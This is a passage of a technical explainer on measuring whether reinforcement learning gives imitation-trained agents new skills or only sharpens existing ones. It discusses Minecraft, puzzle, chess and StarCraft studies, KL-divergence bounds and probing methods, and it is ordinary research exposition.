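Baker and colleagues suggest that the general clone may have had some latent ability to smelt once everything was ready, because it had trained on videos of people smelting. That is plausible, but training on the videos isn't evidence that the clone learned from them. If it smelted in 5% of attempts with the materials in hand, the obstacle for RL was probably reaching that point often enough to practise. If it never smelted in 10,000 such attempts, RL had almost nothing to reinforce.

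The second explanation, catastrophic forgetting, is plausible because the same weights control the agent's behaviour at every stage of the game. While the agent is still learning to collect logs, hardly any of its games reach the later stages. Each update can change what it would do at a furnace, and it earns no reward there that would correct the damage. A KL penalty discourages such changes.

The run may also have stalled because, without the penalty, the policy collected early items so consistently that it stopped trying anything else, even though it could still have made a wooden pickaxe. An agent that fails with the materials in hand could have forgotten how to craft the pickaxe or stopped trying to. To distinguish these, the tester can start the agent closer to the end of the stage, for example with the crafting menu open and the planks already in it. If a single action remains and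 the policy almost never takes it, while the clone often does, forgetting is the more likely cause.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, tried similar starts with OpenAI's finished RL agent and found that a few games can be very misleading. They gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table. In the first game, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. The team wanted to film this behavior, but the agent took more than 500 further games to repeat it. In most of those games, it used the logs and carried on with the task.

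The agent remembers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, so a saved state should include those frames along with the game itself. Otherwise the agent starts with an empty memory but already holds items, which would never happen in normal play.

### A puzzle in which every step can be checked

In the Minecraft work, nobody knows exactly what the clone learned from 70,000 hours of video. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by inventing a puzzle and generating all the training data themselves. The puzzle has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three short strings. A string can also contract back into its letter, so if b expands into dff, dff can contract into b. No two letters share a string, so every contraction has only one correct result.

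The team trained a small transformer (the clone) to imitate a program (the recorded player) that made random legal expansions and contractions, one at a time. The team then gave the clone words to reduce to a given letter, with a limit of 256 tokens for writing out all the steps. In the easiest of five groups of problems, a solution by single contractions just fitted within the limit. Each harder group needed one more contraction than the last, so a solution by single steps would exceed the limit.

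The clone solved 14 of 80 new problems (17.5%) given 1,024 attempts at each. Ten of these were among the 16 easiest, three were in the next group and one was in the third. It solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in a total of 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate on them was below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. After RL with the GRPO algorithm, the model solved problems from both of these groups within 16 attempts.

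The sampling method may partly explain the zero. During RL, the model drew each token from only its five most likely options. If the 1,024 attempts used the same setting, the clone could never have produced a solution that required a token outside the top five at any step.

The reward required only a correct final letter and steps written in the proper form, each starting from the word where the last one ended. An invalid contraction could therefore earn the full reward. To find out how the model was succeeding, the team compared every step with the known rules and sorted it into one of four kinds:

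- A primitive step is a single legal contraction, such as dff to b.
- A macro step does several successive contractions at once. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then going straight from bae to a is a valid macro.
- A parallel step makes separate contractions at the same time, such as dffae to bc.
- A spurious step breaks the rules.

Early in RL, most successful solutions used primitive steps. The number of macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations, and macros outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its macros at earlier checkpoints. RL had therefore produced a set of valid shortcuts that the model reused, and the pretraining data contained none of them as single steps.

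This result depends on the token limit. With a longer limit, the clone might have solved some hard problems by ordinary contractions, and the main gain from RL would then have been shorter solutions. But solution length can't fully explain the clone's failures, because even in the easiest group it failed six of 16 problems that fit within the limit.

### Why imitating successes stopped helping

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the clone by rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model learns to imitate only its own successful attempts. RFT improved faster than RL at first, then levelled off while RL kept improving.

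The audit suggests why. RFT also discovered macros, but it produced many more spurious steps. When a lucky attempt reaches the right letter by way of a spurious step, RFT copies that step along with the good ones. GRPO also learns from the failures. Its push on a step has the same sign as

(share of successful attempts that contain the step) − (share of failed attempts that contain it),

calculated within a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely, whereas RFT makes it more likely.

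With unlimited attempts and very small updates, RFT and GRPO would change the agent in the same direction, which may explain why RFT did so well at first. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the role of failures, because the two methods also used different kinds of updates.

The clone's training data also mattered. In the original data, contractions often came in a row. When the team trained a clone on about as many contractions but with fewer in a row, RL developed far fewer shortcuts. RL needed a clone that had practised sequences, even though the clone had never seen a shortcut. If the same holds for games, RL may work better on a clone trained on long, uninterrupted play than on one trained on the same amount of play cut into separate skills.

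In the letter puzzle, a macro could be just a memorised string. The team therefore repeated the experiment on simplifying logic circuits, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The model first imitated solutions that removed one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of the 40 circuits that this method could solve within the limit, but few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it was tested on four increasingly difficult groups of 40 circuits and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Every step in those solutions was valid.

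The variable names changed in every circuit, so the model could not rely on memorised strings. In all 42 circuits where the two shortcuts required in training applied, it used them correctly. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also used a related shortcut that training had not required. It never used a structurally different shortcut in the 11 circuits where that would have helped. RL had taught operations that transferred to similar cases, but not a general ability to find shortcuts.

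### Varying attempts and turns together

The puzzle's token limit shows why the length of each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both with pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. For each T, the tester runs a separate set of attempts and applies the usual pass@k estimator.

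They trained a language model with seven billion parameters to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions compare two things, so the agent can look up each one separately. Others are bridge questions, such as "What nationality is this film's director?", where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. The team trained one version with RL and another to imitate expert solutions, using the same 200 problems for both. The table shows how many of 100 questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

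| Questions | Base model | After imitation | After RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The RL version scored 33.5% on bridge questions with one attempt, slightly below the base model's 36.3%. It moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse for mathematics and programming. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the agent could do on tasks with dependent steps.

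The evidence for this is weak. The gain is five questions won and one lost. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A copy of the model saved 150 training steps earlier solved only 78 bridge questions. A base model that fails a question 64 times could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6% on it, so it might solve some of the five with more attempts.

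A question that seems to need two searches may need only one. With one search, the base model solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions within 64 attempts, perhaps by guessing or from what it already knew. To test whether an agent can connect two steps, testers should first remove the problems it can solve with one.

A higher turn limit does not always help, either. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) cannot fall as T rises, reasoning that an agent can leave extra turns unused. But on comparison questions, the base model's success rate with one attempt fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five. The proof assumes that the agent behaves the same way under both limits, and real agents may not.

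### More turns, and a small game

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent has to find its way to a goal, and on tasks involving programming, databases, software tools and a computer terminal. The team trained language models with four and eight billion parameters. On every task, the RL versions stayed ahead of the base models up to 128 attempts, the most tested.

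Their lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows the percentage of FrozenLake maps the smaller model solved within eight attempts, with each attempt limited to some share of the full 70 turns. PPO is another RL algorithm, which also trains a network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

| Model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.3 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
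| GRPO | 28.7 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 80.0 |
| GRPO, trained with varying limits | 37.6 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

GRPO led by 11 points at the full turn limit but lost that lead at a quarter of the turns, where PPO still led by 8 points. GRPO also led at the tightest limit when the team trained it with varying turn limits. The weakness therefore came from how the team had trained the agent, and RL in general need not cause it.

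To see what had improved, Zhu and colleagues started both models from the same intermediate states, half from the base model's attempts and half from the RL version's. In FrozenLake they could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. The version trained with GRPO chose better moves on average than the base model in only 42.8% of the states. The team then forced a move away from the goal and compared the models again. From the resulting states, the RL version chose better moves in 65.7% of cases and reached the goal 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model.

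So RL had mainly improved the agent's recovery from mistakes, which also explains why the agent needed extra turns to benefit. By the definitions used here, this is sharpening, because the base model already recovered at a practical rate. A test that used only states from smooth, successful games would not have shown the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that RL helps a model combine actions that are already individually plausible. Their evidence comes from the terminal tasks, where the base model's average surprisal was 12.20 nats for the RL version's actions and 10.25 nats for its own. The difference is only about 2 nats per action, but over the 50 turns allowed it would add up to nearly 100, making the whole sequence extremely unlikely for the base model.

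Both studies are only indirect evidence about game agents. Their base models learned mostly from text, not by imitating recorded play, and FrozenLake is tiny compared with Minecraft. Zhu and colleagues also sampled with top-p at 0.9, which may have kept the base model from finding some solutions. The method carries over most directly, because many games limit moves or time, and an agent's ranking can change with that limit.

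### Does joining known parts count as a new skill?

Researchers disagree about how to describe an agent that completes a sequence whose parts the clone could already do. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that RL builds new procedures from parts that the clone supplies. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, takes a similar view of self-play. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that he describes it as accumulating "micro discoveries" until it reaches ideas unknown to people. Zhai and colleagues also say that RL extended what their agent could do, but they attribute this to reweighting, a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already had.

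The best argument for counting combinations as new skills is that every skill is a combination of simpler parts. The Minecraft clone could already press every key and move the mouse, and making a diamond pickaxe requires no other actions. If a skill built from known parts couldn't count as new, no agent could ever learn a new skill. People using the agent care whether it can finish the task, and a clone that finishes once in 170,000 games effectively can't finish it.

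On the other hand, an agent that only becomes more reliable at each stage may have learned nothing about how the stages fit together. In the ten-stage example, a clone that could save its progress and retry would finish without RL. Calling the improvement a new skill would hide that a simpler method achieves the same result.

The two sides can agree on the measurements if the tester defines the stages in advance and makes each one a recognisable task, such as smelting iron. If the clone then finishes the whole task in the retry test, with a reasonable number of retries from its own saved states, it lacked only reliability, and RL sharpened skills it already had.

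The clone may instead succeed at each stage when it starts from an expert's states but get stuck when it continues from its own, which means it lacks the connection between stages. Zhai and colleagues describe this problem in the five bridge questions that only the RL version solved. The base model's first search found the linking name, but the model didn't turn it into a useful second search.

Retries would not have been enough in the letter puzzle's harder groups, because no chain of single contractions fit within the length limit. The agent needed steps that each replaced several contractions, and only an audit of the steps could show that it had found valid ones. This is the strongest case here for a new skill, but it holds only for that length limit.

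Those who count combinations as skills should also test whether a combination transfers. They can leave some combinations out of RL training and test them afterwards, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with their circuits. In Minecraft, one could train an agent to make iron tools, then give it sand and see how often it smelts glass, which also needs a furnace and fuel. If the RL agent often makes glass and the clone almost never does from the same starting state, RL has taught the agent something about furnaces beyond the sequence it practised.

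## Measuring how far the RL policy has moved

A tester can also calculate the KL divergence between the two policies without having either play games or solve puzzles. For a board game, this needs only one evaluation of each network per position. However, sharpening alone can make the divergence large, and the agent's decision can change even when the divergence is tiny.

### Running the measurement

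1. Choose the positions from the RL policy's games, from the clone's games or from a fixed set.
2. Evaluate both networks at T = 1 in every position, with the same legal moves and the same recent history.
3. Calculate D(RL‖clone) and D(clone‖RL) in each position by summing over the legal moves.
4. Report the average and the spread over positions, and add up the values along each game.
5. Report the entropy of each policy beside them, how often their top moves differ, and where the clone ranked the RL policy's top move.

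The RL policy's games show the changes that affect its play, whereas the clone's games include situations the RL policy may have learned to avoid. A fixed set of positions is best for comparing several RL policies, because otherwise each policy's average is taken over different positions.

Adding up along a game works because the probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Against a fixed opponent, the opponent's moves and the chance events are equally likely whichever policy is playing, so they cancel:

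ln( P_RL(game) / P_clone(game) ) = sum over the agent's moves of ln( RL(move) / clone(move) ).

Averaging this sum over the RL policy's games gives D(RL‖clone) for whole games. Calculating D(clone‖RL) requires games played by the clone. A distance of 0.1 nats per move adds up to 4 nats over a game of 40 moves.

Some games have too many actions to sum over. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ choices at each step. In such games, the tester can estimate a divergence by sampling actions from the first policy in it and averaging the log of that policy's probability divided by the other's. Estimating D(clone‖RL) by reweighting the RL policy's actions is unreliable because, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, the weights have no upper limit where the RL policy has dropped moves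 that the clone plays.

The two directions are sensitive to different changes. Suppose the clone plays A with probability 0.60, B with 0.399 and C with 0.001. One RL policy almost stops playing B, and another plays C much more often.

| RL policy | A | B | C | D(RL‖clone) | D(clone‖RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops B | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| Takes up C | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.46 | 0.35 |

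D(clone‖RL) reacts more strongly to the dropped move and D(RL‖clone) to the new one, but neither depends on whether the change was an improvement.

### Two changes that distance ranks the wrong way

Suppose training changes a policy's probabilities for three moves from 0.42/0.40/0.18 to 0.40/0.42/0.18. The KL divergence is about 0.001 nats in either direction, but a greedy player now chooses the second move instead of the first, which changes the result of the game if the second move wins and the first loses.

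Suppose a clone plays three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tester lowers its temperature to 0.5. The probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The KL divergence of the sharpened policy from the original is 0.09 nats, or 0.12 with the original as the first argument. This is roughly a hundred times the divergence in the previous example, but no training took place and the greedy choice is the same.

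The chess policies of Miłosz and colleagues, whose Elo ratings appeared with the first control, show the same thing in a real network. The table gives averages over the positions each policy reached. The adaptive temperature sharpens play when the result looks settled. The penalties and the entropy bonus each had a strength of 0.01.

| Policy | Temperature | Entropy | D(policy‖clone) | D(clone‖policy) | Probability on the clone's top five moves |
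|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | T = 1 | 1.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Clone | Adaptive | 0.39 | 0.81 | 8.38 | 0.98 |
| RL, no extra term | T = 1 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 7.59 | 0.98 |
| RL, no extra term | Adaptive | 0.06 | 1.03 | 11.04 | 0.99 |
| RL, entropy bonus | T = 1 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| RL, entropy bonus | Adaptive | 0.74 | 0.59 | 2.38 | 0.92 |
| RL, reverse KL | T = 1 | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
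| RL, reverse KL | Adaptive | 0.28 | 0.80 | 6.56 | 0.99 |
| RL, forward KL | T = 1 | 1.56 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| RL, forward KL | Adaptive | 0.33 | 0.78 | 6.42 | 0.99 |

The clone at its adaptive temperature is 0.81 nats from the same clone at T = 1, although the weights and first choices are identical. The two policies trained with KL penalties at T = 1 are only 0.12 and 0.18 nats away. Yet their greedy accuracy on the 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.7% and 94.8%, so some of their first choices must have changed.

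The adaptive rows also show why the tester should evaluate both networks at T = 1. At the adaptive temperature, the KL-penalised policies lie 0.78 and 0.80 nats from the clone, almost the same as the clone's own distance of 0.81 nats at that temperature. Distances measured only from that play would therefore mostly reflect the temperature rule.

In every trained row, D(clone‖policy) is larger than D(policy‖clone). On average, then, these policies mainly stopped playing some of the clone's moves, with little sign that they took up many rare ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that training mostly promoted near misses. Because these are averages, the opposite could still have happened in a few positions.

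The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because each policy was measured on the positions it reached. For example, the KL-penalised policies at T = 1 have lower entropy than the clone but also put less probability on the clone's top five moves. They may have moved probability to moves the clone ranks lower, or they may have reached positions where the clone spreads its probability more widely. Measuring all the policies on the same set of positions would tell these apart.

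### How many lines a policy still plays

Miłosz and colleagues also measured how concentrated each policy's opening play had become. From the starting position, they sampled without replacement from the policy's continuations of four single moves, two by each side. They counted how many of the 197,281 possible continuations they had to draw to cover 95% of the policy's probability.

| Policy | Draws at T = 1 | Draws at adaptive temperature |
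|---|---|---|
| Clone | About 22,000 | About 15,000 |
| RL, entropy bonus | 3,200 | 4,100 |
| RL, forward KL | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| RL, reverse KL | 640 | 700 |
| RL, no extra term | 1 | 1 |

Without an extra term, the policy put 99.9% of its probability on a single line. The two KL-penalised policies still played hundreds of lines, but at T = 1 they needed only about a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as many draws as the clone. Their average distances of 0.12 and 0.18 nats barely indicated this difference. This may be partly because every finished game restarted from the standard opening position, so training returned to it repeatedly.

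The pattern was similar in three well-known opening positions. In a main line of the Ruy Lopez, the clone needed 4,599 samples at T = 1, while the forward-KL policies needed 61 to 73 and the reverse-KL policies 26 to 34. In a sharp line of the Sicilian Defence, the clone needed 13,149 and the reverse-KL policies 7 or 8.

Coverage helps predict how much an agent will gain from repeated attempts, because a policy that plays only one line gains little from a second try. But it doesn't show which lines the policy now favours. Coverage is the same for a policy that always plays the clone's favourite opening and one that always plays an opening the clone never chose, because both need a single draw.

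### What a small distance rules out

Raising the probability of any behaviour has a minimum cost in KL divergence. If the clone shows the behaviour with probability p and the RL policy with probability q, D(RL‖clone) is at least

q ln( q / p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / (1 − p) ).

This is the KL divergence after grouping all outcomes by whether they show the behaviour, and grouping cannot increase KL divergence.

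In a position with two moves, raising the clone's less likely move to a probability of 0.5, equal to the other, requires a D(RL‖clone) of at least 0.002 nats if the other move led by 6.5 percentage points, and 0.22 nats if it led by 60 points. The minimum is 0.83 nats if the less likely move started at a probability of 0.05, and 3.9 nats if it started at 1 in 10,000. If D(RL‖clone) in a position is only 0.1 nats, training can't have made a move the clone almost never played there into the most likely one.

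The chess results fit this pattern. The clone's top move led its second choice by more than 60 points in over 200,000 of the puzzle positions. Miłosz and colleagues found that neither KL-penalised policy lost a correct move in any of those positions.

The formula also works for whole games. A policy whose whole-game distance is 2 nats can show a behaviour in at most 18% of its games if the clone shows it in one game in a million. But a low average does not rule out skills for unusual situations. If a position arises in one game in a hundred, a change of 3.9 nats there adds only 0.039 nats to the average game. The tester should therefore look at the positions with the largest distances as well as the average.

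### Best-of-n as a yardstick

To give a whole-game distance in nats some meaning, a tester can compare it with an improvement that needs no training. The clone makes n attempts, and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. Describe each attempt by u, the share of the clone's attempts that score lower. If ties never occur, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the clone, and the best of n attempts has the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

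∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln( n uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the best attempt is −1/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper limit on the true divergence, which can be smaller. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same limit, along with n − 1 − ln n for the divergence in the opposite direction. Both papers are about language models, but the argument holds for any set of attempts that a judge can rank.

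| Attempts, n | Limit on D(best of n‖clone) | Limit on D(clone‖best of n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 16.0 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1,016 |

Choosing the best of 1,024 games can move the clone by at most about 5.9 nats, so an RL policy at that whole-game distance has moved about as far as this selection could move the clone. The shift is smaller when games are only won or lost. A clone that wins half its games moves only 0.69 nats, because almost any set of 1,024 attempts contains a win. A clone that wins once in a thousand games moves 3.8 nats.

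Whether a policy falls within the limit does not show whether RL sharpened it or gave it new skills. For example, the chess clone learns nothing when its temperature is changed from T = 1 to its adaptive temperature, yet this shifts its policy by 0.81 nats per move. Over a game in which it makes 40 moves, the shift would total 32 nats, and best-of-n would need about 300 trillion attempts to allow that much.

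By the minimum-distance formula, a policy within 5.9 nats of the clone could play a line in up to 48% of its games that the clone plays once in a million. Choosing the best of 1,024 of the clone's attempts could raise that line's frequency only to about one game in a thousand, because best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n. For a particular line, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities is therefore more informative than the total distance.

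Both sides of the comparison must also use the same unit. The formula applies to whole games, so the tester has to add up the distances for each move in a game before using it. Choosing the better of two options at each of 40 moves could move the clone up to 7.7 nats, which is farther than choosing the best of 1,024 whole games would move it.

### Removing the effect of temperature

A lower temperature can account for much of the distance, so the tester can try to subtract that part. The method below illustrates one way to do this and is not an established test.

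1. In each position, apply a range of temperatures T to the clone.
2. Find the T that makes D(RL‖adjusted clone) smallest. There is only one minimum, so a simple search finds it.
3. Record the distance that remains at this temperature, and whether the two policies still have different top moves.

Take the clone with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, and two RL policies that are equally far from it.

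| RL policy | Distance before fitting | Best T | Distance that remains | New top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.07 | Yes |

A change of temperature explains all of the difference for the policy that kept the clone's ranking of moves, but less than a third of it for the policy that reordered them.

Fitting T separately in each position matters when a policy sharpens some positions more than others, as the adaptive chess policies do. A single temperature for the whole game would leave a remainder even for the untrained clone played at its adaptive temperature. But a separate fit can also count real learning as sharpening. In a position with only two moves, it removes any change in their probabilities that keeps their order, even if training taught the agent when to be confident.

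The remainder can also be small even when the top move changes. In the 0.42/0.40/0.18 example, the top move is new but the remainder is at most 0.001 nats. So the tester also needs the rank changes and the prior probability of each new top move.

### When developers limit the distance

A small distance is partly a developer's choice if training penalised departures from the clone. The clone itself pays no penalty, so an RL policy that does at least as well on the penalised goal must earn enough extra reward to cover its own. It follows that

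D(RL‖clone) ≤ (gain in reward) / β.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the gain can't exceed 1, so a penalty of β = 0.1 keeps a successfully trained policy within 10 nats of the clone. The bound can be loose. In the three-move example with β = 0.2, the bound is 1.15 nats, but the best policy moves only 0.68 nats from the clone.

In the chess runs, the policy trained without a penalty was 0.89 nats from the clone after 2,000 steps at T = 1, compared with 0.18 under the reverse-KL penalty and 0.12 under the forward-KL penalty. All three were about equally strong in greedy play. A report of distance should therefore state the strength and direction of any penalty, and ideally include a run without one. In Minecraft, removing the penalty also changed what the agent learned, so a policy trained without one may play differently as well as being further from the clone.

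Vinyals and colleagues applied such a penalty throughout the reinforcement learning of AlphaStar, their StarCraft II program. They had first trained a clone on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players.

To explain why they kept the agents close to human play, Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training makes it less likely to build them again. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. The team also sometimes rewarded its main agents for following build orders sampled from human games, which further encouraged them to play like humans.

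The penalty did not prevent a large improvement. The clone's average rating was 3,699, above 84% of human players on the official online ladder. After 44 days of training, the final agents were rated 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races they played, above 99.8% of ranked players. If a tester found AlphaStar close to its clone, that would partly reflect the penalty and would not show that training had added little.

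### Strength gained close to human play

A program can become much stronger while staying close to human play. Jacob and colleagues added tree search to clones of human chess and Go players, and this search works much like a KL penalty. They cite a result by Grill and colleagues that this kind of search approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the clone, where the penalty is a KL divergence with the clone as its first argument. The constant c in AlphaGo's search formula sets the size of the penalty. The search reproduces the clone when c is very large and picks the move with the highest estimated value when c is near zero.

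Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move and measured how often the program's top choice matched the move a human had played. The three Maia networks copied players at different rating levels, and the Go network copied professionals.

| Clone | Clone alone | Search, best c | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
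| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

In both games, some settings produced agents that won more than 90% of 1,000 games against the clone alone, with both sides sampling at a temperature of 1. These agents also predicted human moves better than the clone did. The match with human play got worse only when the pull toward the clone became too weak.

The distance from the clone and the distance from the players it copied can therefore move in opposite directions. Jacob and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a policy gives to the move a person played. Any fall in cross-entropy is an equal fall in D(humans‖policy), because the two differ only by the entropy of human play, which stays the same. For players rated around 1900, cross-entropy fell from 1.440 for the clone to 1.418 with search at c = 2. Search had moved the policy away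 from the clone and towards the humans, presumably because strong players also look ahead and the clone had copied this imperfectly. At c = 0.5, cross-entropy rose to 1.529. When the recordings are available, a tester should measure the RL policy's distance from them as well as from the clone.

In Diplomacy, where seven players move at once, Jacob and colleagues used a different search method with an explicit penalty, λ × D(policy‖clone). They prove that, in the limit, the final policy's distance from the clone is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

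Jacob and colleagues also filled each game with players drawn at random from eight programs. The λ = 0.001 program averaged 32.9% of the score, the clone 7.9% and a similar search without a penalty 31.3%. Two earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. Playing unlike humans can be a weakness in a game like Diplomacy, where a player needs others to cooperate. They cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning that started from a clone made cooperation break down.

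## Looking for hidden skill inside the clone

The tests so far use only a policy's output, meaning the moves it makes and the probabilities it gives them. A clone can do badly on all of them and still have the skill in question, because a network may work out a good move without playing it. The Minecraft clone's suspected smelting ability would be an example. Reinforcement learning would then only have to connect the skill to the output, which is easier than acquiring the skill.

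A network processes a position in a series of layers, each of which passes on numbers called activations. A tester can read the activations, change them, or adjust the network so that its output shows more of its skill. The methods below range from reading activations to retraining the network, and the tester applies each one to the clone as it was before RL.

| Method | Evidence of hidden skill | Control |
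|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the activations | It reads the right move in positions the clone gets wrong | The same probe on a network with random weights |
| Decode a move from every layer | An earlier layer ranks the right move first, but the output does not | How often similar wrong moves also come and go |
| Steer, by adding a fixed vector to the activations | The clone plays good moves it used to miss | Random vectors of the same length |
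| Ask for stronger play, by setting a high rating | The RL policy's new moves become common | The clone at its best temperature |
| Fine-tune briefly on a few examples | Large gains on positions unlike the examples | The same training for a network without the skill |

### Reading with a probe

A linear probe takes the activation vector h, calculates a score for each possible answer as Wh + b, and picks the answer with the highest score. The tester fits W and b on some games and measures accuracy on others.

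In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tried this on clones of human play. He trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million Lichess games. The networks never saw a board, yet linear probes on the larger one identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on a copy with random weights reached 74.7%, presumably because many squares are easy to guess, so only the gap between the two figures is evidence of what the clone had learned.

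Karvonen also trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. The training text contained no ratings, but a network can better predict a player's next move if it estimates how strong the player is.

Tracking the board is only part of playing well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines something closer to playing skill, whether a network works out its own next move before making the current one. The network studied is a Leela model with 109 million parameters. It is a clone of a search program rather than of people, because it learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network.

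They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller one did not. Counting each side's moves singly, the third move of a solution is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Their probe scored each square y as the possible destination of that move by

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y and h_t are the activations at y and at the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are what the probe learns. It picked the right destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a random network.

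The team then checked whether the network used this information. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. Patching the third move's destination square lowered the log-odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

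*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to positions up to seven single moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines, although the effect varies greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues had chosen favourable cases. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

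### Right moves that disappear in the last layer

Those experiments covered puzzles the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same network's failures, which are more relevant here because a hidden skill is one that doesn't show in the output.

They used the logit lens to find out which move each layer favours. For a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head, the final part of the network, which turns activations into move probabilities. This gave a complete policy for every layer. These policies then played a tournament, always choosing their most probable move. Ratings rose from 351 for the bare input to 993 after six of the 15 layers, 1,117 after twelve, 1,670 after fourteen and 2,268 for the full network.

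In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the full network did not. To collect clear cases, the team discarded puzzles that a smaller network could solve. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, given the moves before it, which shows that it could finish the line. This left 8,648 positions.

Most of these solutions look risky. About 87% involve a sacrifice, 77% begin with a check, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of the positions, the network played a quiet move instead. In 63% of the positions, it still ranked the right move first just before the last layer's final processing step, so it usually overrides that move at the very end.

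The network also has a value head, which forecasts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the positions, it forecast a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network played, so a program that used it to choose between those two moves would almost always have chosen correctly. But those forecasts are for positions after the move. In the larger Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained with RL, the forecast before the move often did not show that the position was winning. In the positions that RL later corrected, the clone's forecast chance of winning was typically only 0.02 higher than its chance of losing.

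Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the overridden puzzles. A probe found the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also cut the single connection that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore still contributing to the right move, but not enough to make it the top choice.

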